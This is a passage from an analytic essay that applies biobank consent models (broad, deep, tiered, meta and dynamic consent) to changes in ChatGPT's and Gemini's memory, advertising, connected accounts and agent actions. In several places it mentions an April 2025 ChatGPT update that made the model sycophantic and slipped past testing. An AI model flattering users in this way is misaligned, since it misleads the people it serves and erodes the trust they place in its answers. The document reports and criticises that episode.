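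Chomanski and Lauwaert question whether people need to read all this material. They appeal to the right not to know, which in bioethics allows patients to refuse medically relevant information. In one example, a Jehovah's Witness asks his doctor to do everything possible but not to tell him whether this includes a blood transfusion. His consent is uninformed, yet the doctor does not seem to wrong him by going ahead. Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that someone who accepts a website's cookies without opening the policy has made a similar choice. That choice can also be sensible, since by one estimate reading every policy people accept would cost more than $780 billion in lost productive time.

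This reply works for the April 2025 notice, which had a "Learn more" button that the person was free to ignore. It is less convincing for the original agreement. Chomanski and Lauwaert imagine doctors who leave a patient a description of the treatment in a closed envelope, which the patient chooses not to open. The right not to know can excuse a person from reading what is available, but users in 2024 could not have declined a description of the 2026 system, because there was nothing yet to describe.

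Users who click past a notice also may not have decided to remain ignorant. Solove argues that people often avoid thinking about things they care deeply about, so their failure to read a policy does not show that they are content with it. Chomanski and Lauwaert address only the complaint that online consent is uninformed. They leave open whether it is voluntary, so their argument would not show that a user with no real alternative had validly consented.

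### Duties in place of consent

Solove would keep consent but weaken its effect. He calls most consent to the use of personal data "murky", meaning somewhere between full consent and none, and thinks it should give companies only a weak and limited licence. Four duties would restrict what companies could do with that licence.

| Duty | What Solove would require | How it might apply to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
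| Obtain consent appropriately | Stronger methods of asking as the risk rises, and no manipulation | A notice might be enough for a new conversational style, but using email would need an explicit yes |
| Respect reasonable expectations | No use that people would not reasonably expect, even if a privacy notice mentions it | Users could challenge the use of memories to choose advertisements |
| Loyalty | The company puts people's interests before its own | OpenAI could not make a model more flattering just to keep people subscribed |
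| Avoid unreasonable risk | Consent does not count if the risk to the person or to society is unreasonable | OpenAI could not rely on a user's agreement to excuse an agent that made payments without basic safeguards |

Companies would often be unsure whether a particular use was allowed. Solove sees this as an advantage, because a company that might later lose its permission has a reason to be careful. He expects courts and regulators to work out the details case by case, and he accepts that the duties would achieve little without rigorous enforcement.

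Unlike consent, such duties can cover problems nobody thought to ask about. A duty to avoid unreasonable risk, for example, could have required OpenAI to test the April 2025 update for sycophancy before releasing it.

Pistilli and Trevelin also want to move responsibility from users to developers, who would choose defaults that protect privacy and design systems that need to ask for consent less often. In a related article, *Can AI Be Consentful?* (Hugging Face, 2025), Pistilli asks whether some uses of personal data are risky enough to require a community's approval or a legal ban. Medicine already relies on more than consent. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* notes that many medical decisions are justified by balancing values such as beneficence and justice, not by respect for the patient's autonomy.

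Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, see similar problems with consent across American law, including in data privacy, employment and criminal punishment. They conclude that reforming the rules of consent will usually fail to protect vulnerable people, because much of the problem lies in background conditions such as unequal power. Despite these failures, they call consent indispensable to a legal order that values autonomy.

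Replacing people's choices with rules can be criticized as paternalistic. Solove has acknowledged this since his earlier article, which described a "consent dilemma" in which consent often fails but paternalistic measures deny people a choice even more directly. Some people want to trade their data for a discount or let an app track their location. Chomanski and Lauwaert add that critics who call such choices too uninformed may be assuming they know a person's circumstances and welfare better than the person does.

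Solove replies with a comparison to drugs and vehicles. Regulators keep a drug off the market if its benefits do not outweigh its risks, and people can choose among the rest. Safety standards for vehicles likewise leave people free to ride motorcycles, which are much more dangerous than cars.

How strong the charge is depends on the rule. A ban on remembering health details would frustrate a user who wants ChatGPT to remember a nut allergy when suggesting recipes. A duty of loyalty would let ChatGPT remember the allergy but prevent OpenAI from using that knowledge against the user's interests. Someone would still have to decide what those interests were, though. For example, a loyal provider would probably have had to withhold the sycophantic update even from users who liked it.

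## Broad consent: one agreement to a limited range of changes

Solove's duties would protect people whatever they had agreed to. Defenders of broad consent to biobank research also leave most later decisions to others, but they think the donor can authorise this in advance. Someone who gives blood to a biobank can know what kinds of research it supports and how it chooses between proposals, even though nobody can yet list the studies. If that is enough for valid consent, the argument from ignorance fails for biobanks, and an assistant's provider might be able to get one lasting agreement to a range of changes.

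### Agreeing to a kind of use

The philosopher Neil Manson, O'Neill's co-author, argues in *The ethics of biobanking* that all consent is to types of action. Nobody who joins a clinical trial approves each thing the staff will do. Participants agree to let people in a certain role carry out certain procedures, so the staff don't ask them again when a new researcher replaces another. Broad consent works the same way but covers wider types of action. In *The biobank consent debate*, Manson adds that a broad agreement can be informed or uninformed, just as a specific one can. Donors make an informed decision if the biobank tells them truthfully what kinds of research it will allow and what kinds of researcher will have access.

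*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) compares broad consent to letting a friend order for us at a restaurant. We delegate choices like this all the time without losing any autonomy that matters. We don't need to read the menu, but we want to know how the friend will choose, what she will consider and what she is trying to achieve. Donors likewise need to know about a biobank's goals, values and procedures more than about its individual studies.

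The restaurant case is easy partly because the friend has no stake in the order. If the restaurant paid her a commission on the lobster, we would want to know that before letting her order for us. In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) acknowledge a similar danger in research, where scientists could exploit donors' ignorance to get permission for studies the donors would have refused had they known the details. Defenders of broad consent therefore want outside control over how researchers use the permission. The danger is greater with a company that makes money from the assistant it is changing.

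Bruns and Winkler also argue that if the critics are right that broad consent can never be informed enough, a biobank would have to turn away donors who want to give it. Yet some people simply want to support medical research and trust the biobank to handle their samples with care. In a German study that Bruns and Winkler cite, most cancer patients preferred broad consent, and consent to each study was the least accepted option. They add that telling donors about a study is different from asking them to approve it. A biobank could announce every study and let anyone who objects withdraw.

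Other critics say that donors have a continuing right to control their samples, which a single agreement takes away. Manson accepts that the right exists but denies that a biobank infringes it by asking for lasting permission. Suppose a woman asks to borrow a friend's car on Sunday to visit a sick relative, and says she needs to be able to rely on it. By agreeing, the friend gives up most of her freedom to change her mind, but nobody has wronged her. A biobank makes a similar request, and anyone who dislikes its terms can say no. This defence depends on the request being truthful and free of coercion. Refusing is also easier for a donor, who usually loses no service, than for someone who would lose an assistant they use every day.

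### A framework instead of a list of studies

Defenders of broad consent have to say what donors agree to, if not to particular studies. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, say donors agree to a "framework for future research of certain types", which includes the kinds of research the biobank may support and the arrangements for deciding which projects qualify.

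Steinsbekk and colleagues compared broad consent with dynamic consent and found several weaknesses in dynamic consent's online system. Regular requests about individual projects could encourage the therapeutic misconception and turn the ethical review of research into a task for each donor. Most donors reading a message at home cannot examine a study's methods and risks as a committee can. Steinsbekk and colleagues concluded that broad consent remains a good solution for long-running biobanks, though they would borrow some of dynamic consent's methods of keeping in touch with donors.

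Boers and colleagues argue in a 2015 article, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*, that the donor agrees to let other people govern the research. When giving blood, the donor can examine the biobank's purpose, privacy protections and rules for approving studies, because these already exist. The donor can therefore understand what they are consenting to, as an authorisation theorist requires.

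Christine Grady and colleagues proposed a practical form of broad consent after a workshop at the NIH. Zeiger (2015), in *Workshop on the use of biospecimens calls for broad initial consent*, reports their five reasons for asking donors for consent. Asking shows respect, lets donors control whether researchers use their samples, lets them judge whether the risks are acceptable, lets them decide whether to contribute to research goals, and promotes transparency and public trust. None of these reasons requires a separate request for every study. The biobank would ask once, a two-step review would check later uses, and a website would let donors follow the research, comment on it and opt out.

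Grady and colleagues rely partly on surveys of more than 100,000 people around the world. Most respondents wanted a say in whether researchers used their tissue, but cared less about which studies it went to. The exceptions included cloning, commercial research and sometimes research with indigenous populations. Grady and colleagues suggest using such surveys to write limits into the original agreement, so that a biobank could exclude work its donors would probably object to. The surveys show that many people would accept broad consent, but not how well they would understand what they were accepting.

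### Deep consent

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, think that broad consent in its usual form does not protect donors well enough. They set three tests for any form of consent to biobank research:

- Donors must learn about the relevant risks and benefits.
- Donors must be able to judge whether the research fits their values.
- Protection must last as long as the biobank keeps the sample, with a real opportunity to reconsider and withdraw.

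Broad consent can be well informed. Once the biobank has the blood, the main risk to the donor is that personal information will leak or be stolen. This risk depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares its material, which staff can explain at the start. Because staff ask only once, they can also spend more time with each donor.

The other two tests are harder for broad consent to meet. A donor who agreed to medical research in general may object to a particular study. After ten years, the donor may also have forgotten about the sample, in which case a right to withdraw is of little use.

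Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore argue that broad consent must also be "deep". Before approving a study, a reviewer would have to decide whether it falls within the range donors agreed to, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. To make this possible, the original agreement would state the biobank's core values and any kinds of research it excludes. The biobank would also write to donors regularly, perhaps once a year, about recent results, newly approved studies and future plans. Under the consent form, the biobank would lose its permission if it stopped sending these reports.

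The reports would go out even when there is little to report. Mikkelsen and colleagues considered contacting donors only about relevant changes, but then someone would have to guess what each donor finds relevant. They see donors' freedom to ignore the reports as an advantage over repeated requests for consent. They also accept that a clearly stated range would block some worthwhile research, and that a reviewer would sometimes approve a study that a particular donor objects to.

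Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, object to the emphasis on leaks and other harms because people may also want to decide which research purposes they support, even if their information is perfectly safe. Reviewing each study's scope partly answers this objection, but only if the stated range mentions the purposes donors care about. The Havasupai could have learned little about studies of schizophrenia or ancient migration from the term "medical research."

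### How the law treats broad consent

American researchers used various broad consent forms for years before the revised Common Rule defined the practice. According to HHS, the US health department, broad consent as the rule defines it can sometimes replace ordinary informed consent when researchers store or reuse identifiable samples and data. Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* explains that researchers do not have to ask again for a later use that fits the agreed terms if they meet certain conditions, including a limited ethics review.

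The revised rule also limits how vague the agreement can be. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Elements of Broad Consent*, it must include a general description of the types of research, with enough information for a reasonable person to expect that the consent would permit the research that later takes place. Where relevant, researchers must also say whether someone may profit commercially from the samples and whether the research might include whole genome sequencing, two uses that donors might not think of on their own.

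European law is less settled. Under the GDPR, researchers can justify using sensitive personal data on the grounds of consent, the public interest or the needs of scientific research. Wiertz and Boldt report that scholars disagree about whether broad consent, as biobanks usually practise it, meets the GDPR's standard or whether consent must be narrower. Researchers could avoid the dispute by relying on another ground, but people would then lose the chance to compare the purposes of the research with their own values and adopt those purposes as their own.

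The Common Rule covers research that the US government conducts or supports, so it does not govern an ordinary update to ChatGPT. Its reasonable-person standard is still a useful test of how far an old agreement extends.

### Steinberg's institutional answer

In *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, Steinberg observes that people seem able to give informed consent in some settings where the future is just as unknown as it is with AI. He infers that ignorance undermines consent in some contexts but not others. The difference lies in the surrounding institutions, because consent that is not perfectly informed can still be valid if they protect a person's autonomy.

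A biobank shows how this could work. The donor cannot foresee a study that someone will propose in ten years, but a committee can reject it if it falls outside the agreed range, and the donor can leave. These safeguards partly replace the knowledge that the donor would have in an ordinary trial, but the donor still has to know roughly what the committee is there to protect.

If Steinberg is right, a provider could make users' consent valid either by giving them more information about future models or by building institutions that make it reasonable to agree without it. The biobank debate suggests that these institutions would have to provide a stated range of changes, secure handling, independent review, and a right to withdraw, with regular reports so that users can continue to exercise that right.

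### What an assistant would need

OpenAI could have asked users in 2024 for permission to change how ChatGPT selects, stores and updates what it remembers, to give them better answers. It could have promised to ask again before drawing on new kinds of material or using memories for any other purpose. Users could have understood this agreement without knowing how the 2026 memory system would work.

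An agreement can be called "broad consent" and still have no limits. Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2017) note that writers define the term differently, and Wiertz and Boldt find no common standard for separating broad consent from unrestricted consent. A promise to "improve the service" would barely limit a provider, since it could describe almost any change as an improvement.

**Secure handling.** A provider can encrypt its stored conversations and limit which employees may read them. It has less control once an agent sends a user's address to a restaurant or fills in a form on another company's website. Critics of broad consent point out that nobody can be sure which protections are adequate for information whose future uses are unknown. Assistants make adequate protection even harder to judge, because a later model may infer an illness or a pregnancy from remarks that seemed harmless when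 the user typed them. Secure storage also doesn't stop the provider itself from using the conversations for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements.

**Independent review.** Someone also has to do the ethics committee's job, separately judging whether a change is safe enough to release and whether it falls within what users agreed to. OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update concerned the model's behavior. OpenAI could not have used even a perfect test for flattery to determine whether people who had agreed to a list of notes had also agreed to the use of all their old conversations.

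The provider could set up its own review board, which would know the product well and could work quickly. Mikkelsen and colleagues allow a biobank's administrators to judge whether a study is within the agreed range, so defenders of broad consent do not always insist on an outside reviewer. But a biobank's administrators do not usually sell the research to the donors. Employees judging whether users had agreed to advertising would know which answer their employer wanted. Data protection authorities are independent and have legal powers, but they often investigate a product only after its release.

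An outside board with the power to delay a release would come closest to an ethics committee. It could concentrate on changes to what information the assistant keeps, who receives that information and how the provider uses it, along with major changes to the model's manner, without examining every bug fix. GPT-4o's major updates were few enough for a board to review them all. Board members would need access to unreleased products, which the company might resist, and pay from an independent source.

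American regulation of medical devices offers a partial precedent. Under a law passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a company whose software detects signs of stroke in brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided its accuracy stays above a certain level. The plan would not let the company start using the software to diagnose tumors.

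This arrangement shows that an outside body can approve a range of changes to an AI system in advance. But the FDA judges whether the device will remain safe and effective, and its approval does not show that any patient agreed to the changes. Stroke software also has one intended use and fairly clear measures of success, whereas people use ChatGPT for tax questions, recipes and conversations about their divorce, so no single measure would be enough. If OpenAI had written such a plan in 2024, the plan might have left out a test for sycophancy, as the company's actual checks did.

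**Withdrawal and regular reports.** A biobank can stop using a donor's sample in new studies. An assistant's provider could stop using the memories it has stored about a person, delete them and let the person take a copy elsewhere. OpenAI offers deletion and an off switch, and it publishes release notes. Mikkelsen and colleagues would expect more, because users have to look for release notes and a notice about one feature doesn't cover the others. A yearly report could put the notes about the toddler, the use of old conversations and the advertisements on one page, so that someone who had accepted each change separately could see their combined effect.

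### When an old agreement expires

Even a carefully stated range can go out of date. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm call this the expiry problem in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*. A biobank's methods, purposes and governance may drift beyond what its donors agreed to. Their article responds to Manson, who did not accept that the problem was as serious as they claimed and objected to the cost of meta consent, the solution they developed. They reply that a national platform would avoid that cost.

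On Manson's account of consent, a permission covers a type of action and does not lapse just because time passes, so a defender of broad consent might not worry much about expiry. A donor's agreement to research on heart disease covers a heart study that uses a new technique, but it never covered a study of schizophrenia. The biobank only has to check each proposal against the agreed range and go back to the donor when one falls outside it. Bruns and Winkler take a similar position and add that, within that range, both researchers and donors must be able to rely on the original transaction.

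Broad consent handles changes of purpose fairly well, since a committee can usually tell whether a study is about heart disease or schizophrenia. New methods are harder to handle. A heart study has the same purpose whether or not it sequences donors' whole genomes, but donors may care about the sequencing itself. The American rule that researchers must mention possible sequencing reflects this.

Changes in governance are an even harder problem for defenders of broad consent. If donors consented to a system of governance, they agreed to its committee and rules. Suppose a company buys the biobank and replaces an independent committee with its own staff. The research may still be on heart disease, but the donors have lost their reason for trusting other people to choose the studies. Defenders who argue that donors consent to a system of governance should therefore accept that a fundamental change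 in that system requires a new agreement.

Assistants have versions of both problems. The same list of notes about someone's job, family and moods may reveal more to a stronger model. And in June 2026 OpenAI began replacing the list that users could inspect with a summary that may leave things out. Users had no committee to protect them in 2024, so their main form of oversight was the ability to read the list and delete items, which the new system weakened.

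### Did the 2024 agreement cover the later changes?

In 2024 OpenAI told users about one memory feature but did not set out a range of future ones. A general clause allowing a provider to change its service would not supply that range, because a clause without limits amounts to blanket consent. The fairest way to infer a range is to ask what a reasonable person would have expected the 2024 description to include. That person had agreed to a list of notes they could read and delete, which would be used in later conversations and perhaps to improve OpenAI's models.

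| Change | Within the 2024 description? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models replace GPT-4o | Probably | The assistant still answers questions with the help of the same notes |
| Sycophantic update, April 2025 | Yes in kind | Users could expect adjustments to the model's manner, but the checks failed |
| Use of all past conversations, April 2025 | No | ChatGPT draws on material that it never saved as a note |
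| Ranking of saved memories, October 2025 | Yes | ChatGPT uses the same notes in a different order of importance |
| Advertisements that can draw on memories, February 2026 | No | The notes serve a new purpose |
| Use of connected email for personal answers, May 2026 | No | The material comes from outside the person's conversations with ChatGPT |
| Automatic memory with a summary, June 2026 | In part | Users could expect ChatGPT to correct old notes, but not to use material that they can't see in a list |

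OpenAI could defend the use of past conversations by defining the range of changes by their purpose. On this reading, people who switched on memory agreed to let ChatGPT use information about them to give better answers, and old conversations only add more of the same kind of information, which users had typed into ChatGPT themselves.

But the list let people see what ChatGPT would carry from one conversation to the next and remove whatever they did not want it to use. Someone who discussed a divorce in June 2024 and found no note about it had good reason to think the subject would not come up again. OpenAI could have asked for the wider permission in 2024 and did not, so it is fairer to read the agreement narrowly. Even the reading based on purpose would not cover advertising, because choosing an advertisement does not improve the answer. Commercial use was also one of the exceptions in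 the surveys that Grady and colleagues cite.

Some of the 2026 changes do not depend on the old agreement. People made a new choice when they connected an email account so that ChatGPT could send messages, or when they created a dot. The 2024 description did not include OpenAI's estimates of users' ages, but consent may be the wrong test for them. The GDPR sometimes lets researchers rely on the public interest instead of consent, and protecting children might similarly justify estimating users' ages without their agreement.

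Even the changes that fit the 2024 description lacked broad consent as its defenders mean it, because no independent body checked them against what users had agreed to and nobody had promised regular reports. This may not matter much for a newer model or a better ranking of notes, which an ordinary reading of the original agreement already covers. The use of old conversations, email and memories for advertising went further, and OpenAI needed a new agreement for each.

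## Tiered consent: separate choices for separate kinds of change

Broad consent requires people to accept or refuse several changes together. Someone might have wanted ChatGPT to draw on old conversations but not to use them to choose advertisements. A broad agreement covering both would not have allowed that choice. Tiered consent would let them accept one and refuse the other.

### How tiers work in research

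Researchers divide the uses of samples and data in several ways. Mikkelsen and colleagues list tiers for particular diseases, for public and private research, for identified and anonymous use, and for particular institutions or researchers. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Related to the Inclusion of Individuals* describes a simpler scheme with three levels: the current study only, the current study and future studies of a specific condition, or any use.

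*Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes genome studies at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three consent procedures. The first offered only public release of their data, the second offered public release or no release, and the third added the option of restricted release. Only the third suited someone who was happy for other scientists to study their genome but did not want it made public.

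According to *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, tiered consent is easiest to use when a biobank collects samples to study one condition, because researchers can simply ask whether donors would also allow research on other conditions. If the biobank supports many kinds of research, listing them all would be "burdensome and uninformative". The biobank also needs a reliable way to follow each donor's choices. Wiertz and Boldt report a proposal for standard labels that would record those choices with the samples.

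ChatGPT resembles the general-purpose biobank because people use it for almost everything. It has too many uses to list on a consent menu, but a menu of the main kinds of change could be fairly short.

### Meta consent

Meta consent adds a choice of how researchers should ask about each category. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested the first part of such a system in Denmark with a smartphone app. The full system would work like this:

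1. The operator explains how researchers may use health data and what each type of consent means.
2. For each type of data, such as patient records, and each type of research, such as commercial research, the person picks one of four rules: ask about every study, ask only about broad categories of research, always allow, or never allow.
3. The person sees an overview of these choices, with an estimate of how many requests they will bring and how much they will limit research.
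4. When researchers propose a study, the system checks the person's rules and sends a request if the rules call for one.
5. The person can change the rules at any time and gets regular reminders to review them.

If researchers ask people about every study, people may start agreeing out of habit, but if researchers never ask, people lose control over their data. Ploug and Holm wanted to avoid both problems with meta consent, which directs requests to the people who want them. In the Danish test, 62% of the 221 people who completed the app wanted a request for every private commercial study, compared with 30% for public research.

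Manson accepts that people may like having this choice but denies that biobanks owe it to them. He writes in *The biobank consent debate* that donors might also like a free laptop, and taxpayers might like to choose their own tax system. A biobank has to weigh donors' preferences against the burden on research. Even if most donors chose broad consent, it would need a system for asking everyone again, because any of them could later change their rules. If 30,000 donors wanted a request for each study, the biobank could message them all instantly but would still have to wait for each one to reply. Manson concedes that nobody has reliable figures for these burdens.

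Ploug and Holm also appeal to autonomy. People can attach conditions to their consent, so respecting their autonomy might seem to require letting them design it. Manson replies that a truthful request doesn't wrong someone who is free to refuse it. If a camera's owner wants a call before it is used in the rain, a borrower who agrees and then doesn't call wrongs the owner. He does nothing wrong if he instead explains that he will be out of reach, and asks someone else when the owner objects. Manson thinks a biobank may likewise offer only broad consent, because it needs many donors but can do without any particular one.

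Ploug and Holm responded in an article with the same main title, *The biobank consent debate*, arguing that Manson's account of the costs was incomplete and that his analogy misrepresented how biobank research is conducted. Manson (2020), in *The case against meta-consent*, answered that meta consent is permissible but "ethically omissible", so a biobank does no wrong by leaving it out. He added that Ploug and Holm had made their position harder to defend. They believe that broad consent expires, yet they include it among the options. A biobank would therefore have to go back even to people who had chosen broad consent to avoid frequent requests. The regular reminders in Ploug and Holm's design would help with this but add to the burden Manson complains about.

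Manson's argument is weaker for someone who already uses an assistant. A borrower who wants to lend the camera to a friend can't defend this by saying that the owner was free to refuse the original loan. The cost objection is also weaker, because providers already store settings for every account and their software can check them automatically. Choices about the model itself would be more expensive, since OpenAI would have to keep running an old model for everyone who wanted to keep it.

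### Five tiers for an assistant

Most changes to ChatGPT's memory and abilities involve remembering, inferring, acting, connecting to other accounts, or training on chats. Users could make some sensible decisions about each in advance without knowing how a later version would work.

A user could decide what the assistant may remember from one conversation to the next. The options might be notes the user asks for, notes the assistant chooses to make, or anything in past conversations. A user could also exclude certain subjects. Someone going through a divorce might want help with it but not want it to come up in a conversation about holidays.

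Inference needs its own choice because people may be glad that an assistant remembers what they said but object to the conclusions it draws. An assistant has to draw some conclusions to answer a question, so this tier should cover only those it keeps for later. Users cannot list these conclusions in advance, but they can rule out subjects, such as pregnancy or mental health, and ask to see any stored conclusion before the assistant relies on it.

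Actions differ in how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the user could undo it. A user might let an agent look up opening hours and draft emails freely, but want to approve every email before the agent sends it. For purchases, the user could set a spending limit.

For each connected account, the user could decide whether the assistant may only read or also make changes, and whether it may use what it reads for other tasks. The person who linked Gmail to find a lost message could then have let the assistant search their email but refused to let it use their email to personalize other answers.

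Training on chats is probably the easiest tier for users to decide in advance, because refusing has little effect on the assistant they use. A cautious user can refuse now and agree later, but someone who agrees may be unable to get their data out of a trained model.

### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer

ChatGPT already separates several of these choices. Some accounts have one switch for saved memories and another for chat history, though OpenAI says that turning off saved memories also turns off chat history. Users control training with a different setting, "Improve the model for everyone", and they can disconnect apps individually. The memory settings have no separate switch for inferences.

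ChatGPT's memory controls may do less than a user expects. If a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from their old chats. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete the source. To fully remove a saved memory, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps.

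Google's Gemini long used one setting for choices that ChatGPT kept separate. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes the "Keep activity" setting, which saved a user's chats and also let Google train AI models on them. Turning it off disconnected some apps, including Google Workspace, and stopped Gemini from using a remote browser to complete tasks. Users who did not want Google to train on their chats therefore had to give up features unrelated to training. They also could not use Google's new page for viewing and correcting what Gemini remembered about them, which required Keep activity to be on, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026).

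In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, a paying subscriber complained about having to choose between keeping project history and protecting privacy. The subscriber wrote that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic already let people refuse training without losing their history.

Google announced a similar separation in November 2026. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that over the following weeks, Gemini users worldwide would become able to keep their chat history without allowing training. The change is worse in one respect for people who turn history off, because Google will keep their future chats for about two months, up from 72 hours under the old setting.

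Gemini's permissions for actions come close to meta consent. Users can choose "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". Like the rules in the Danish app, these options range from refusal to case-by-case requests to standing permission. Meta consent may therefore be more practical for assistants than it has been for biobanks, at least where users can see what the assistant is about to do.

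### Uses that fit no tier

Even a well-designed menu can fail to cover a later use. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who agrees to cancer research, assuming it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in one type of cancer research. The biobank recorded her agreement but not her reason, so its staff may use her sample in a way she would have refused.

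Some research also falls between categories. A donor might accept public research and refuse private research, but public institutions often work with companies and may share patents with them. The biobank then has to exclude the sample from every borderline study or let its staff decide, which gives the donor less control than the menu seemed to offer.

Advertising raises the same problem for assistants. A user could have answered all five questions above without saying anything about advertising, because the questions cover what the assistant does and where its information comes from, but not whom that information is meant to benefit. The menu would need another choice about purposes.

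Tiered consent should also have a rule for anything it does not mention. The safest rule would be for the provider to ask before going ahead. Wiertz and Boldt suggest something similar for research, where people who dislike the available categories could choose specific consent and decide study by study, though this takes more work for everyone. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* describes an approach that takes less work, in which people write rules that approve or reject studies automatically. A rule such as "never use my conversations for marketing" could cover a product that nobody had thought of when the user wrote it.

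### When permissions combine

Two permissions that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a user lets an assistant remember a nut allergy and also lets it book restaurants. The assistant may then tell every restaurant it contacts about the allergy. The user might welcome this, but never agreed to send health information to strangers. Google warns in its notice that Gemini may share sensitive information, including information from connected apps, with other companies to complete a task.

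Five yes-or-no choices produce ten pairs, and few users would want to answer a question about each. One solution is to apply the stricter answer when two conflict. The Danish app would need such a rule too, because a person could always allow research on their samples but never allow commercial research, and a company might then propose a study of those samples. It would also help if assistants asked users just before information leaves their account. Google's Gemini already does this before it makes a phone call for someone, by confirming what it will tell the other party.

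Combinations also make it harder to withdraw consent. If someone disconnects Gmail from ChatGPT, ChatGPT can no longer read new email, but past conversations that used the old email remain. Unless the person deletes those too, information from the disconnected account may still affect ChatGPT's answers through its memory of past chats.

### Who draws up the menu

Mikkelsen and colleagues object that any set of categories reflects the values of the people who designed it, so minorities with different values may get less protection. Wiertz and Boldt reply that the public could help choose the categories. Ploug and Holm based their categories on the data in Danish registries and on public debate, but accept that a working system would need a much more rigorous process.

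A company that designs its own consent choices can discourage people from refusing an unpopular one by tying it to a useful feature, as Google did with training and history. It can also decide which uses need consent. Google says that, under European Union and British data protection law, it relies on consent for Gemini's memory but on its "legitimate interests" when it uses chats to improve its models. People in the EU and Britain can still opt out of training, but Google does not treat their consent as the legal basis for it.

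Defaults also matter, because a setting that starts on needs no decision from the user. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found that Google's help pages in early November listed Keep activity as on by default for adults. McNeal reported that history and training would both be off by default under the new system, but did not say what would happen to people who already had Keep activity on.

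When companies redraw a category, they also have to decide how to treat users' earlier choices. AndroidGuys reported that when Google renamed an earlier Gemini setting "Keep Activity", it stayed off for people who already had it off. But BGR's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI* describes a new search history setting that starts on for people who had two older settings on, and that lets Google use their data to train AI models. Companies have good reason to leave a new setting off for people who refused the old one, but much less reason to turn it on for people who agreed, since they may have agreed to something narrower.

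### Which tiers the later changes needed

If OpenAI had offered the five tiers in 2024, the person in the running example could have decided in advance about some of the later changes, but not all.

| Change | Tier it would have needed |
|---|---|
| Newer models replace GPT-4o | None of the five |
| Sycophantic update, April 2025 | None of the five; better testing would have helped more than another choice |
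| Use of all past conversations, April 2025 | Remembering, and inferring where ChatGPT kept its own conclusions |
| Ranking of saved memories, October 2025 | Remembering, with no new permission |
| Estimates of users' ages, January 2026 | Inferring, unless protecting children justifies them without consent |
| Advertisements that can draw on memories, February 2026 | A further tier for purposes |
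| Use of connected email for personal answers, May 2026 | Connecting and remembering |
| Automatic memory with a summary, June 2026 | Remembering and inferring |
| Sending email, using websites and running "dots", June to September 2026 | Acting, and connecting where another account is involved |

OpenAI created a separate setting for one of the most important changes, the use of past conversations. But it apparently turned the setting on for people who already used memory, treating their silence as consent. It could have used the same menu to get their consent by leaving the setting off and using its notice to ask whether they wanted to turn it on.

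## Ongoing re-consent: asking again when something changes

Under ongoing re-consent, the provider asks users for a new agreement whenever something relevant changes, for example by leaving a new setting off until the user turns it on. Unlike broad and tiered consent, this doesn't require anyone to predict what kinds of change will come. But the provider has to decide which changes to ask about, and users have to keep considering its requests.

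### Consent as a continuing process

Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic consent: a patient interface for twenty-first century research networks*, argue that people exercise autonomy through decisions made over a lifetime, so it is not static. Someone who was happy to share health data at thirty may feel differently after a diagnosis. Research guidelines already treat consent as a continuing exchange, but a paper form records only the decision made at the start. Online systems make it possible to give people more control over their information, and Kaye and colleagues think respect for persons means giving them as much as is reasonably achievable.

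In a dynamic consent system, participants can use an online account to set different rules for different kinds of research. The software attaches the rules to each person's data in machine-readable form, so a laboratory that receives the data also receives the limits on its use. Participants can refuse one kind of study without leaving the biobank, and Kaye and colleagues expect this to keep some people who would otherwise withdraw completely. They acknowledge that the system costs money to install and that some participants lack internet access.

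*'CTRL'* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, built for an Australian study that planned to recruit up to 5,000 patients with rare diseases or cancer. Patients usually sign a paper form first and can then register online. After a three-minute video, they make choices about the genomic test, taking part in the research, which results they want back, and who may use their samples and data in future. For the last two, they can answer "not sure", which the system treats as "no". They can change their answers later, and the study team gets a daily report of any changes.

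The CTRL team considered letting participants choose different kinds of research for each organisation, but decided this would be too complicated. Some changes of mind also could not take full effect, because researchers cannot retrieve data they have already shared. Similarly, a user cannot take back their address once an AI agent has given it to a restaurant.

OpenAI already has much of what a dynamic consent system needs, including a settings page and a way to reach users inside the product. It differs from CTRL mainly in how it treats people who don't answer. CTRL counts uncertainty as a refusal, whereas OpenAI apparently counted silence about past conversations as consent.

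### Four ways to respond to a change

A provider can publish a change, notify users, apply the change unless they object, or wait for them to agree. OpenAI publishes many changes in its release notes. Notifications reach users directly but may come after the change, as with ChatGPT's "Memory updated" messages. In April 2025, OpenAI apparently expanded ChatGPT's memory unless users objected. It waited for agreement in March 2026, when users had to reconnect Dropbox or Notion to get the updated version.

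Silence can amount to tacit consent only if people know it will count as agreement, have time to respond, and can easily object. A notice that someone closes while hurrying to draft an email hardly meets these conditions.

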